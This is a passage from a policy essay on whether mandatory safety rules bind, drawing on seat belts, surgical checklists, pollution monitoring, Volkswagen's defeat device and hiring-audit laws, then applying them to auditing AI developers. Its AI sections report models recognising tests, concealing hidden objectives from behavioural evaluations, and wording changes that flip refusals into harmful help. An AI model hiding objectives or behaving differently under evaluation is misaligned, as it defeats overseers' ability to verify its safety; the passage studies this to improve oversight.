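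The second possibility is known as risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers who feel protected drive less carefully. He studied the 1966 American rules that required manufacturers to fit belts and other safety equipment, not the later laws that required people to wear belts. He estimated that the rules had led to more accidents but made each one less harmful, so the number of drivers killed was about the same.

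If seat belts make drivers reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die, because they face the extra danger without the protection. Cohen and Einav tested this by looking only at changes in belt use that resulted from new laws, whose timing depended mostly on politics, and found no significant effect on deaths outside the car. Simple comparisons, including their own, link higher belt use to more of these deaths, but they are misleading because people are more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous.

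Anderson and colleagues mostly found the same with 22 more years of data, although a few versions of their analysis showed more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) had earlier found that drivers compensated somewhat, but that the safety equipment had a much larger effect than the change in behaviour. In an interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), Peltzman calls his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He still defends the theory and says his critics dispute only how large the effect is in particular cases. The evidence from belt laws indicates that the effect is small.

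Optimists may even compensate less than other people. A seat belt makes speeding more attractive only to the extent that the driver worries about crashing. A driver who thinks a crash is nearly impossible sees almost no benefit in the belt, and so has little new reason to speed. Likewise, a developer that adds a required safeguard it considers pointless probably would not release a more dangerous model because of it, though it might well have released that model anyway.

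### What the surgical checklist requires

Wearing a seat belt protects even a driver who thinks it is useless, but a surgical checklist depends more on what the people using it are thinking. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, which the operating team reviews in three stages: before the anaesthetic, before the first incision, and before anyone leaves the room. Team members confirm the patient's identity and the planned operation, check that the patient has had antibiotics if appropriate, and introduce themselves by name and role. Some of these steps prevent specific mistakes, while the introductions are meant to make people more willing to speak up if something goes wrong.

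In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues published a study of the checklist in eight hospitals in different countries. After the hospitals adopted it, the complication rate fell from 11 to 7 per cent and the in-hospital death rate from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent. Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide programme within weeks of the study's publication. From July 2010 the Canadian province of Ontario made hospitals report publicly how often they used a checklist, and in January 2011 Canada's hospital accreditation body made checklists a required practice.

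Hospitals in Ontario had to report the percentage of their operations in which the team used the checklist. A coordinator, often a nurse in the operating room, decided whether the team had completed it. In the first half of 2013, almost all of the 97 large community hospitals reported 99 or 100 per cent, and the lowest figure was 91.6 per cent.

### The Ontario results

Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, used health records from 101 hospitals to see whether patients did better after hospitals introduced the checklist. They compared three months of operations before each hospital's change with three months after it, leaving out the three months immediately on either side. The comparison covered about 109,000 operations before and 106,000 after, and adjusted for differences in patients' age and health and in the type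 of operation.

| | Before the checklist | After the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals: complications | 11.0 per cent | 7.0 per cent |
| Eight hospitals: deaths | 1.5 per cent | 0.8 per cent |
| Ontario: complications | 3.86 per cent | 3.82 per cent |
| Ontario: deaths | 0.71 per cent | 0.65 per cent |
| Ontario, patients admitted to hospital: deaths | 1.71 per cent | 1.58 per cent |
| Ontario, emergency operations: deaths | 4.51 per cent | 4.12 per cent |

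None of the changes in Ontario was statistically significant, and no single hospital had a significant change in deaths. The checklist may still have helped, since the plausible range for its effect ran from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise. If the observed fall was real, it would mean about 64 fewer deaths among patients in the later period, which would be well worth a few minutes per operation. But the range rules out anything close to the halving of deaths in the original study.

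### Why the checklist did less in Ontario

Many critics blamed the way hospitals used the checklist. Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, wrote an editorial alongside the study, which The Hospitalist covered in *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Critics suggested that hospitals had exaggerated their compliance and that teams had gone along with the checklist grudgingly. If so, a good deal of Ontario's compliance was nominal.

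The compliance figures cannot settle this, because the hospitals reported them themselves and they describe 2013, nearly two years after the last operations in the study. Urbach and colleagues worked from records and a survey, so they did not see how teams used the checklist. But incomplete use is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* points out that the original eight hospitals did not complete every item either, and their results still improved sharply.

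Enthusiasm for the checklist also seemed to make little difference. Some Ontario hospitals introduced it as early as June 2008, two years before the reporting rule took effect, while others waited until the summer of 2010. Urbach and colleagues assumed that the early adopters were keener, and found that patients at those hospitals did no better. This is a rough test, since a hospital's managers can be keen when its surgeons are not.

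Another criticism was that the study gave teams too little time to change their habits. Urbach and colleagues got similar results with longer and shorter periods, but a change in culture could take years.

Ontario also had less room to improve, because its death rate was already less than half that of the eight hospitals. This too explains only part of the difference. Patients admitted to hospital in Ontario had a death rate of 1.71 per cent before the checklist, slightly higher than in the original study, but that rate fell by about 8 per cent instead of by half.

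A less popular explanation, which Urbach and colleagues defended in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), is that the checklist was never as effective as people believed. Halving deaths would have been a larger effect than its individual steps combined could be expected to produce, and larger than estimates of how many surgical deaths better care could prevent. North American hospitals had already required some of the steps for years. The original study also had no comparison group, so other improvements at the eight hospitals could have been mistaken for the effect of the checklist. The Ontario study had no comparison group either, but in its case this would tend to make the checklist look more effective than it was.

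### Programmes that trained teams

When Urbach and colleagues published, they knew of only two kinds of programme that had matched the original study's results. One combined the checklist with training for the whole surgical team, and the other used a more comprehensive system with several checklists. Haynes and others later reported fewer deaths after inpatient surgery in South Carolina, where hospitals had joined a structured checklist programme voluntarily.

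These results fit the idea that the conversation matters more than the form. But 97 of Ontario's 101 hospitals had also used some special programme or training to introduce the checklist, so a rule that only requires training can't be enough. The quality of the training presumably matters, and that is about as hard to put in a statute as the quality of the conversation. The voluntary programmes are also limited as evidence for mandates, because the hospitals that join them probably take safety more seriously than those that don't, and a hospital that was optimistic about its own risks might never have volunteered.

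Ontario's experience does not prove that surgical teams were only ticking boxes, but teams that were could have reported the same 100 per cent. Seat belts hardly have this problem, because an observer at an intersection can see whether a driver is wearing one, and a belt fastened reluctantly works as well as any other. Some AI precautions are similar. A law might require a developer to keep a copy of its model on computers with no internet connection, and those computers are equally isolated whether or not the developer thinks the model is dangerous. Testing a new model for dangerous abilities is more like the surgeon's pause, because people who are sure they will find nothing can complete every step without looking very hard.

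### Drivers, surgeons and companies

The belt results are too encouraging a guide to how companies would respond to a mandatory rule. Wearing a belt takes almost no money or effort, so c in the compliance condition is close to zero, and even a driver with a b of 0 will buckle up to avoid a small chance of a small fine. The same driver might not buckle up if the belt cost a month's wages. The invented developer has much more to gain by refusing, because its safety practice costs $40 million. Drivers also bear much of the harm from their own mistakes, while an AI developer can cause harm that falls mostly on other people.

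The size of a fine may influence companies more than it influences drivers. Drivers did not respond noticeably to it, perhaps because few people know what the fine is. A company with lawyers will know the maximum penalty and can work out whether complying is cheaper than paying it.

Hospitals resemble AI developers more than drivers do because they are organisations. In Ontario, the ministry asked each hospital for its checklist compliance rate, the hospital asked a coordinator, and the coordinator watched the surgical team. Everyone in that chain could satisfy the request by passing on a figure near 100 per cent, and a hospital that honestly reported 80 per cent would have looked worse than its neighbours. A developer's executives who ask staff whether the required tests are finished could be given similarly unreliable assurances. But people within an organisation also disagree. A nurse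 who thinks the surgeon is overconfident can use the checklist as a reason to speak up, and a required test could give a worried engineer a similar reason, even at a company whose executives expect the test to find nothing.

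## What a regulator can observe

A fine can deter careless testing only if the authorities can tell a careless test from a proper one. Observability is how well an outsider can tell whether someone carried out a required practice. It depends on whether the practice leaves a trace, how hard the trace is to fake, and whether a missing trace proves a breach. Seat belt use is easy to observe. The belt is visible through the windscreen, faking one is hardly easier than wearing one, and where the law covers everyone in the front seats, anyone there without a fastened belt is in breach. A surgical checklist also leaves a trace, and a missing form is a breach if the hospital must complete one for every operation, but the form is easier to fake because a team can tick the boxes without having the discussion the checklist requires.

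### Air quality on unmonitored days

A genuine trace of pollution can still mislead a regulator if polluters know when it will be measured. The US Clean Air Act requires every county to keep airborne particles below national limits. A monitoring site costs about $41,000 a year to run if it samples every day and $21,000 if it samples every sixth day, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let many sites use the cheaper schedule. It publishes each year's sampling dates in advance.

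Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to estimate particle pollution on the other five days. A NASA instrument passes over at about 10:30 each morning and infers the amount of particles in the air from the sunlight they scatter and absorb. Zou compared its readings on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. The six-day cycle falls on a different weekday each time, so weekly patterns in traffic and industry could not produce a regular difference between the two kinds of day.

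The air was 1.6 per cent more polluted on unmonitored days, roughly the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. There was no such gap around sites that took samples every day, or around monitors for other hazardous pollutants that had no legal limit, although most of those monitors followed the same six-day calendar. At sites that eventually closed, the gap was about 2.1 per cent while they operated. It disappeared after they closed because pollution rose on the former monitoring days.

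The average is small because most counties had little to gain from gaming the schedule on most days. The gap exceeded 7 per cent when a county's particle readings in the previous month had been above the annual limit, but Zou found no gap when they had been far below it.

Local governments probably contributed to this. A county that breaks the limit faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal highway money, and its officials see the readings before factory managers do. Many cities issue warnings on bad-air days, asking residents to drive less and save energy, and these warnings were about 10 per cent more likely to begin on a monitoring day. That difference accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings Zou examined, so the warnings are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

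The places that gamed inspections had reason to fear failing them. An optimistic developer expects to pass, so it has less reason to do the same. But if it knew when an inspection was coming, it could still save money, for example by assembling a full testing team only for the weeks before the visit.

More frequent measurement seems to help. The gap was below 0.3 per cent and not statistically significant around sites that took a sample every third day, although Zou found some gaming at those far from a daily monitor. *Informed Enforcement* reports that when China introduced real-time pollution monitors, officials took more and better-targeted action against local firms, and total pollution fell.

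### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen exploited a known test procedure rather than a known date. To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer must show that the car's emissions are within legal limits, and it knows exactly how the laboratory test works. Volkswagen installed software that detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

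During the test, the software turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, starting with the 2009 model year. The laboratory results were accurate in that the cars did meet the standard during the test.

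Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) fitted portable equipment to three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, and drove them on routes chosen to represent a range of American driving conditions. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxide that the standard allowed, and the other emitted 5 to 20 times the limit (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015).

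These measurements did not prove that anyone had cheated, because a large gap between road and laboratory emissions could mean only that the official test represented ordinary driving badly. Diesel vehicles around the world emitted more nitrogen oxides on the road than their laboratory tests implied, and a study summarised by the research institute SEI attributed 76 per cent of the excess to trucks and buses. The EPA and California's air regulator, CARB, investigated further and demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted what the software did, as CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* recounts. In 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

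This was deception, because a company that believed its cars were clean would have had no reason to write software that recognised the test. But road measurements would also have exposed a manufacturer that was honestly mistaken. The researchers could take these measurements because the cars were already on sale. Outsiders can similarly test an AI model once its developer releases it, but not while it is still inside the company.

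### Benchmarks and crash tests

Legislators might want an AI equivalent of the car crash test, a standard benchmark that every model must pass before release. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring method, so the results would be easy to publish and compare.

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that a benchmark could not do for AI models what a crash test does for cars. If a car withstands a crash at 100 km/h, engineers can expect it to withstand one at any lower speed, because they understand how speed and construction affect the damage. Nobody has a comparable theory of what determines an AI model's answers. A model can pass a test by picking up on accidental patterns in the questions, and a good score does not guarantee safe answers to questions that were not in the test.

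To show how fragile safety scores can be, researchers gave 11 models 160 dangerous requests based on an existing benchmark, such as how to smuggle cocaine, each in 20 versions. The versions differed only in the formatting and wording of the surrounding instructions. Changing a few characters was sometimes enough to turn a refusal into detailed help. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5 per cent between versions, and for one by as much as 20 per cent. All 11 were small models well behind today's best, so the figures may not apply to current models.

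The missing theory may matter less for common harms than Stanovsky and colleagues suggest. Doctors can learn a lot from a drug trial without fully understanding how the drug works, because the patients in the trial resemble those who will take it later. Similarly, a test based on a fair sample of real conversations could estimate how often a model gives bad medical advice. The test would be much less useful for estimating the risk from someone who tries thousands of wordings until one produces instructions for a weapon.

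*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that a regulator can use behavioural tests to show that a model has a particular ability, or to measure a specified kind of bias, but not to show that the model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals one during the test produces the same results as a model that never had one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are deteriorating, and models now often recognise tests, which weakens test results as evidence.

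Like Volkswagen's software, an AI model can behave differently in a test, but no engineer has to program it to do so. A developer could therefore report a misleadingly good result while sincerely believing it.

Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model, such as measurements of its internal activity while it answers. They accept that these methods cannot yet settle the question alone, and outside evaluators seldom have the access to use them. They also compared the access that outside evaluators usually get with the evidence that seven governance documents call for, including California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. That access was not enough to check every kind of claim in any of the seven.

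### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor check it every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates that it uses the software. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Researchers have counted how many employers posted an audit.

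The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7. A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

The law applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. Suppose two employers judge candidates by an interview and the same software's score. If one gives the score 60 per cent of the weight and the other gives it 40 per cent, only the first needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the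 law covers it, and nobody outside can see how its recruiters weigh the score.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for the required documents from 391 employers in October and November 2023. They searched as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
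| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The students found no audit for 95 per cent of employers, but a missing audit did not prove that an employer had broken the law. The employer might not use hiring software, or might have decided that its software fell outside the law's definition. It might still be looking for an auditor, or might have posted an audit that the students did not find. Other employers might have broken the law because they had never heard of it, or might have paid for an audit and kept it private. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

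The count therefore does not give a compliance rate, because the students could have found the same 14 audits at very different rates of compliance. If only the 14 employers with New York jobs and a posted audit used covered software, every covered employer had posted an audit. If half of the 267 employers used it, only about one in ten of those covered had posted one.

The researchers also wrote to employers, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used hiring software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. The law bound that employer in the sense that it changed its conduct, but a student searching the website could not have distinguished the employer from one that ignored the law.

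The audits that employers did post are also hard to interpret. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, which could mean that the software was mostly fair or that employers withheld bad results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below 0.8, and several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer with a bad ratio has a good reason to keep it private, since publishing it could help someone sue for discrimination. A lawsuit can cost far more than the fine, which the researchers put at no more than $547,500 a year.

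The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, but applicants rarely know enough about an employer's methods to complain. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the department's first two years of enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers, reports in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) that 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls about hiring software never reached the department because the city's hotline misrouted them. The department found one problem in the bias audits posted by 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

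The department could have found those 17, and better training might be enough to catch similar ones in future. But its staff can't learn from posted audits whether a company that posted nothing should have posted something; they have to ask how the company makes its decisions. The department has agreed to interview employers and request demonstrations of their software where appropriate.

The city could also have required every employer with jobs there to post either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered software. A missing document would then have proved a breach, and the city could have punished false statements. But an employer that underestimated how much its recruiters relied on the software's score would have signed the statement and skipped the audit.

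### Which AI safety practices an outsider can see

Coverage should be less of a problem for frontier AI laws that use a threshold of computing power, because a developer has less room to interpret a number than a word like "substantially". But even when everyone agrees that a developer is covered, some practices that a law might require are much easier for a regulator to observe than others.

| Practice | What an outsider can see | How easily a developer could fake it | Whether a missing trace proves a breach |
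|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | The whole document | Publication is hard to fake, but the content can be empty | Yes, if the law covers the developer |
| Reporting an evaluation result | The reported result and, after release, the model's behaviour | Fairly easily before release, less so afterwards | Only if the law requires that result to be public |
| Putting enough effort into an evaluation | Whatever the developer chooses to describe | Easily | No |
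| Protecting the model's weights from theft | Almost nothing | Easily on paper, less so in front of an inspector | No |
| Controlling the use of a model inside the company | Almost nothing | Easily, by not mentioning the use | No |

Anyone can check a company's website for a safety framework, so a developer that has to publish one will probably do so even if it considers this pointless. But a reader cannot see whether the staff follow it.

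**Evaluation results.** Outsiders can repeat some of a developer's tests once the model is public. Their results may differ for innocent reasons, for example if the developer tested an earlier version or removed the safeguards. A developer that reports a great deal can still leave out what a reader most needs. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examined the published safety report on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The company had scored transcripts of its automated tests for signs that the model recognised the test and let this affect a real choice, and 43 per cent met that standard. But cheema found little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour had changed, so a reader could not tell how far to adjust the other results.

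A report that a model gave no dangerous help with biology doesn't by itself show how hard the developer looked. The testing could have been an afternoon of obvious questions or several weeks of work by virologists. If the developer found a dangerous ability, it evidently looked hard enough, but a finding of no danger means little without details of who did the testing, for how long, and whether the safeguards were off. The biology trial with 153 novices was informative partly because the researchers published such details, including how likely they were to miss a real effect.

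A law could require developers to disclose the same details about their own tests. This might work better on optimistic developers than on dishonest ones. A developer that thinks an afternoon of testing is enough has no reason to hide how long it tested, and a regulator could then object. A dishonest developer could inflate the hours, and a regulator would need internal records, such as test logs and payments to experts, to find out.

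**Weight security.** A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. An outsider can't tell good security from bad until somebody steals the weights. Even then, the developer itself may not notice, because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place. Publishing the defences in detail would help thieves, but an inspector inside the building could check a good deal, including whether the computers holding the weights are connected to the internet.

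**Internal use.** AI companies increasingly use their own models for research, sometimes before the public knows the models exist. Suppose a law requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before its staff start using it. An optimistic developer might give its engineers the model a month before testing it, expecting no harm from the delay. The company's own logs would record the order of events, but an outsider would have no launch date to compare with the test date. Unless the developer has a legal duty to report internal use, or an employee speaks up, a regulator may not know the model exists.

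## Who verifies compliance and who pays them

A government with too few inspectors can make firms hire outside auditors. The High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat required this in 1996 for factories likely to pollute heavily, because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported the results to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

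Auditors were probably inventing some of their measurements, even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, too little to cover a proper one, which cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant.

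### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement for two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules and left the rest under the old system.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

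The engineers eventually took repeat readings at some plants under the old system too. Auditors there had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the repeat readings put 59 per cent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that figure to about 5 per cent.

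About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could have been due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings.

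The proportion of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for those plants. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. Both groups faced the same limits and the same regulator, so better verification made an existing rule bind the plants that had reason to fear punishment.

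All the plants in the reformed group got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. The reform's effect is unlikely to have come simply from attracting better auditors, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution where the new rules applied.

The evidence about the bonuses is weaker. Reported pollution at the reformed plants fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. This suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own, but the researchers did not randomise when the bonuses began, and something else could have changed at the same time.

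The parts probably also depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe, and an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still win more business if auditors were not assigned at random. A legislature that copied only the central fund should not expect an 80 per cent fall in false readings.

### Why an optimistic firm needs an outside check

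Gujarat's auditors were mostly dishonest rather than mistaken, but an optimistic developer's reports can be wrong even if everyone involved is honest. A developer that thinks a 3 per cent risk is only 0.6 per cent chooses its precautions on that basis and reports 0.6 per cent when a law requires it to disclose the risk. A regulator who relies on that report also underestimates the risk.

Penalties for false statements do not help when a developer underestimates its system's risks, because the developer believes what it wrote. Someone with separate evidence, or at least separate judgement, has to correct the estimate.

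An optimistic developer could also choose a lenient auditor without meaning to. Suppose it interviews three auditors, who would put the risk at 1, 2 and 3 per cent. It will probably find the first the most sensible. Assigning auditors at random would prevent this as well as bribery. An optimistic developer is at least likely to cooperate during the audit, because it expects to pass.

### Methods of checking an AI developer

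Document review is the simplest way to verify compliance. An auditor who reads a developer's full risk assessment can find missing steps and weak arguments, as METR did when it criticised the survey behind one of Anthropic's assessments. But the auditor cannot tell from the assessment alone whether staff did the work it describes.

An auditor with access to the model can run separate tests, preferably with the safeguards switched off to see what the model could do if someone got around them. The results apply only to what the auditor tested. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit could correctly find a company's main product well controlled but miss a riskier model that only its staff use. Giving a model a new tool or loosening a filter can also make an accurate finding out of date within days.

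Interviews can show how a company makes decisions in practice, including whether anyone can delay a release and whether staff routinely cut corners. They are less useful for estimating the risk if the whole staff shares the executives' optimism.

An auditor can also repeat a sample of the developer's tests to check whether the developer ran them as described and whether it published only the favourable results. But repeating an easy test will produce the same reassuring result. Brundage and his colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own measures and standards of success, as well as checking the company's.

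A developer could still leave a model out of the audit altogether. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers a harder version of this problem, in which rival states want to check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Inspectors would have to establish that the computing each state declares follows the rules, and that no state is doing large-scale computing it hasn't declared. The report describes six largely independent layers of verification.

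| Layer | What it could establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | What the chips were used for, from logs they keep | Needs secure chips and trusted suppliers |
| Devices that intercept data between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs trusted computers to repeat some of the work |
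| Whistleblower programmes | Almost any violation that staff know about | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies in a false account | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Hidden data centres and other violations | Other parties find the evidence hard to check |

The last three layers need little new technology. The hardware layers could probably be evaded until engineers solve several open problems, and much of their equipment does not exist yet. All six layers target large operations that use thousands of chips for several months.

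Secure hardware could prove that a developer trained the model it declared and ran the test it reported, but not that the test was hard enough. An inadequate test is the more important problem when the developer underestimates its system's risks. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verifying compliance with a technical rule does not show that the rule makes AI safe.

Whistleblowers can help a regulator when a company's management underestimates a risk, but not when everyone at the company does. A regulator who heard from one of NASA's more worried engineers would have learned something that management's statements, however honest, did not contain.

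### Four levels of audit

Brundage and his colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers of an audit know how much confidence to place in it. Many of these researchers work for organisations that test or audit AI, and would benefit if audits became common. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
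|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out; practice that differs from the documents |
| 2 | Several months, $1 million or more | Negligence; selective reporting of results | Problems outside the sample; hidden models; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion |
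| 4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

The first two levels are better at finding mistakes than fraud, so they suit a developer that is optimistic rather than dishonest. But a level 1 auditor accepts much of what the company says without checking it, including its mistakes. A level 2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, so level 2 is probably the cheapest level that would correct much of the developer's optimism. Even at several million dollars, the audit would cost much less than the $40 million safety practice in the invented example.

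### What tests can and cannot certify

Some claims would remain uncertain even after a good audit. Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests cannot rule out a hidden objective. They call a safety claim "fragile", even if it is true, when an independent party cannot reliably check it or when the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it.

Measuring a model's internal activity might work better. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment that used linear probes, simple statistical tools trained to recognise patterns in that activity. The probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. But the probes required internal access that outside evaluators seldom get, and a probe trained on familiar kinds of deception might miss a new one.

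In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) are much more optimistic about testing from the outside. Under their proposal, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions the system must handle. A statistical procedure then estimates an upper limit on the system's failure rate, and the system passes only if that limit is low enough.

For an image classifier, the procedure takes a correctly classified picture and makes many small random changes to it, such as adding glare. After each change, it records the classifier's confidence score for the highest-scoring wrong answer. If those scores follow a bell curve, or can be transformed to fit one, the procedure uses the curve to calculate the chance that a random change would cause an error. It repeats this for many pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

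This would stop an optimistic developer from deciding how much risk is acceptable. But developers would help define the range of conditions, and an optimistic one might leave out situations it considered unlikely. The formal guarantee also fails if the scores don't fit the curve, which often happens when the method tests language models on misspelled text.

Very low failure rates are also hard to verify. Levy and Perl illustrate their method with an automatic braking system that may fail no more than once in a billion hours, but this is a proof of concept and they did not certify a real system. The inequality they use to calculate the margin implies that estimating an average failure rate to within one in a billion, with 99 per cent confidence, would take about 2.3 billion billion sampled inputs, compared with about 2.3 million for an estimate to within one in a thousand.

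The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests for well-defined properties such as robustness to specified changes, and Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks and conditions outside the certified range. Such a certificate could be useful for a braking system on ordinary roads, but not for ruling out deliberate misuse of a language model.

### Making non-compliant providers exclude themselves

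Regulators would have less to verify if unsafe providers stayed out of the market voluntarily. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism for this. A provider pays an entry fee, C, and chooses a licence whose value depends on how its system performs in the regulator's tests. The licence sets a limit, at most R, on how much the provider can charge. A non-compliant provider cannot expect to recover the fee from any licence on offer, while a compliant one can find a licence worth more than the fee.

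One version works like a series of bets. After n tests, the licence is worth

C × (1 + λ₁(h₁ − τ)) × … × (1 + λₙ(hₙ − τ))

up to the maximum R. Here h is the system's score on each test, τ is the average score it must beat, and λ is the size of the bet, which the provider chooses within limits. If the system's true average is no higher than τ, the licence cannot be expected to grow beyond C, whatever bets the provider makes.

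In an experiment, the researchers set the fee at 15 and the maximum at 250, and tested two models that identified land and water birds. One model broke the rule by relying heavily on the background of the photograph. Its licence never recovered the fee, while the compliant model's licence reached the maximum.

The mechanism works perfectly only if every random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant. Mathematicians call a set of probability distributions a credal set if it contains all mixtures of its members and includes its own boundary. Suppose a rule requires at least 70 per cent accuracy for both men and women. One model scores 95 per cent for men and 55 per cent for women, and another does the reverse. Both fail, but a provider that switches between them at random scores 75 per cent for each group and passes. A checklist of several requirements often has this weakness.

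The proof assumes that each provider knows how its own system performs. A provider that wrongly believes it complies violates this assumption. Suppose a rule requires a model to refuse more than 90 per cent of dangerous requests. The fee is $15 million, the regulator tests the model on 20 random requests, and the provider sets λ at 1. Each refusal then multiplies the licence's value by 1.1, and each failure multiplies it by 0.1.

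| Refusal rate | Expected value of the licence after 20 requests |
|---|---|
| 85 per cent | $5.4 million |
| 90 per cent | $15 million |
| 95 per cent | $39.8 million |

A provider that knows its model refuses 85 per cent of requests would stay out, because it would expect to lose nearly $10 million. If it wrongly believes the rate is 95 per cent, it expects to gain about $25 million and pays the fee, so an optimistic provider does not exclude itself. Conversely, a provider with a compliant model may stay out if it wrongly believes the refusal rate is only 85 per cent.

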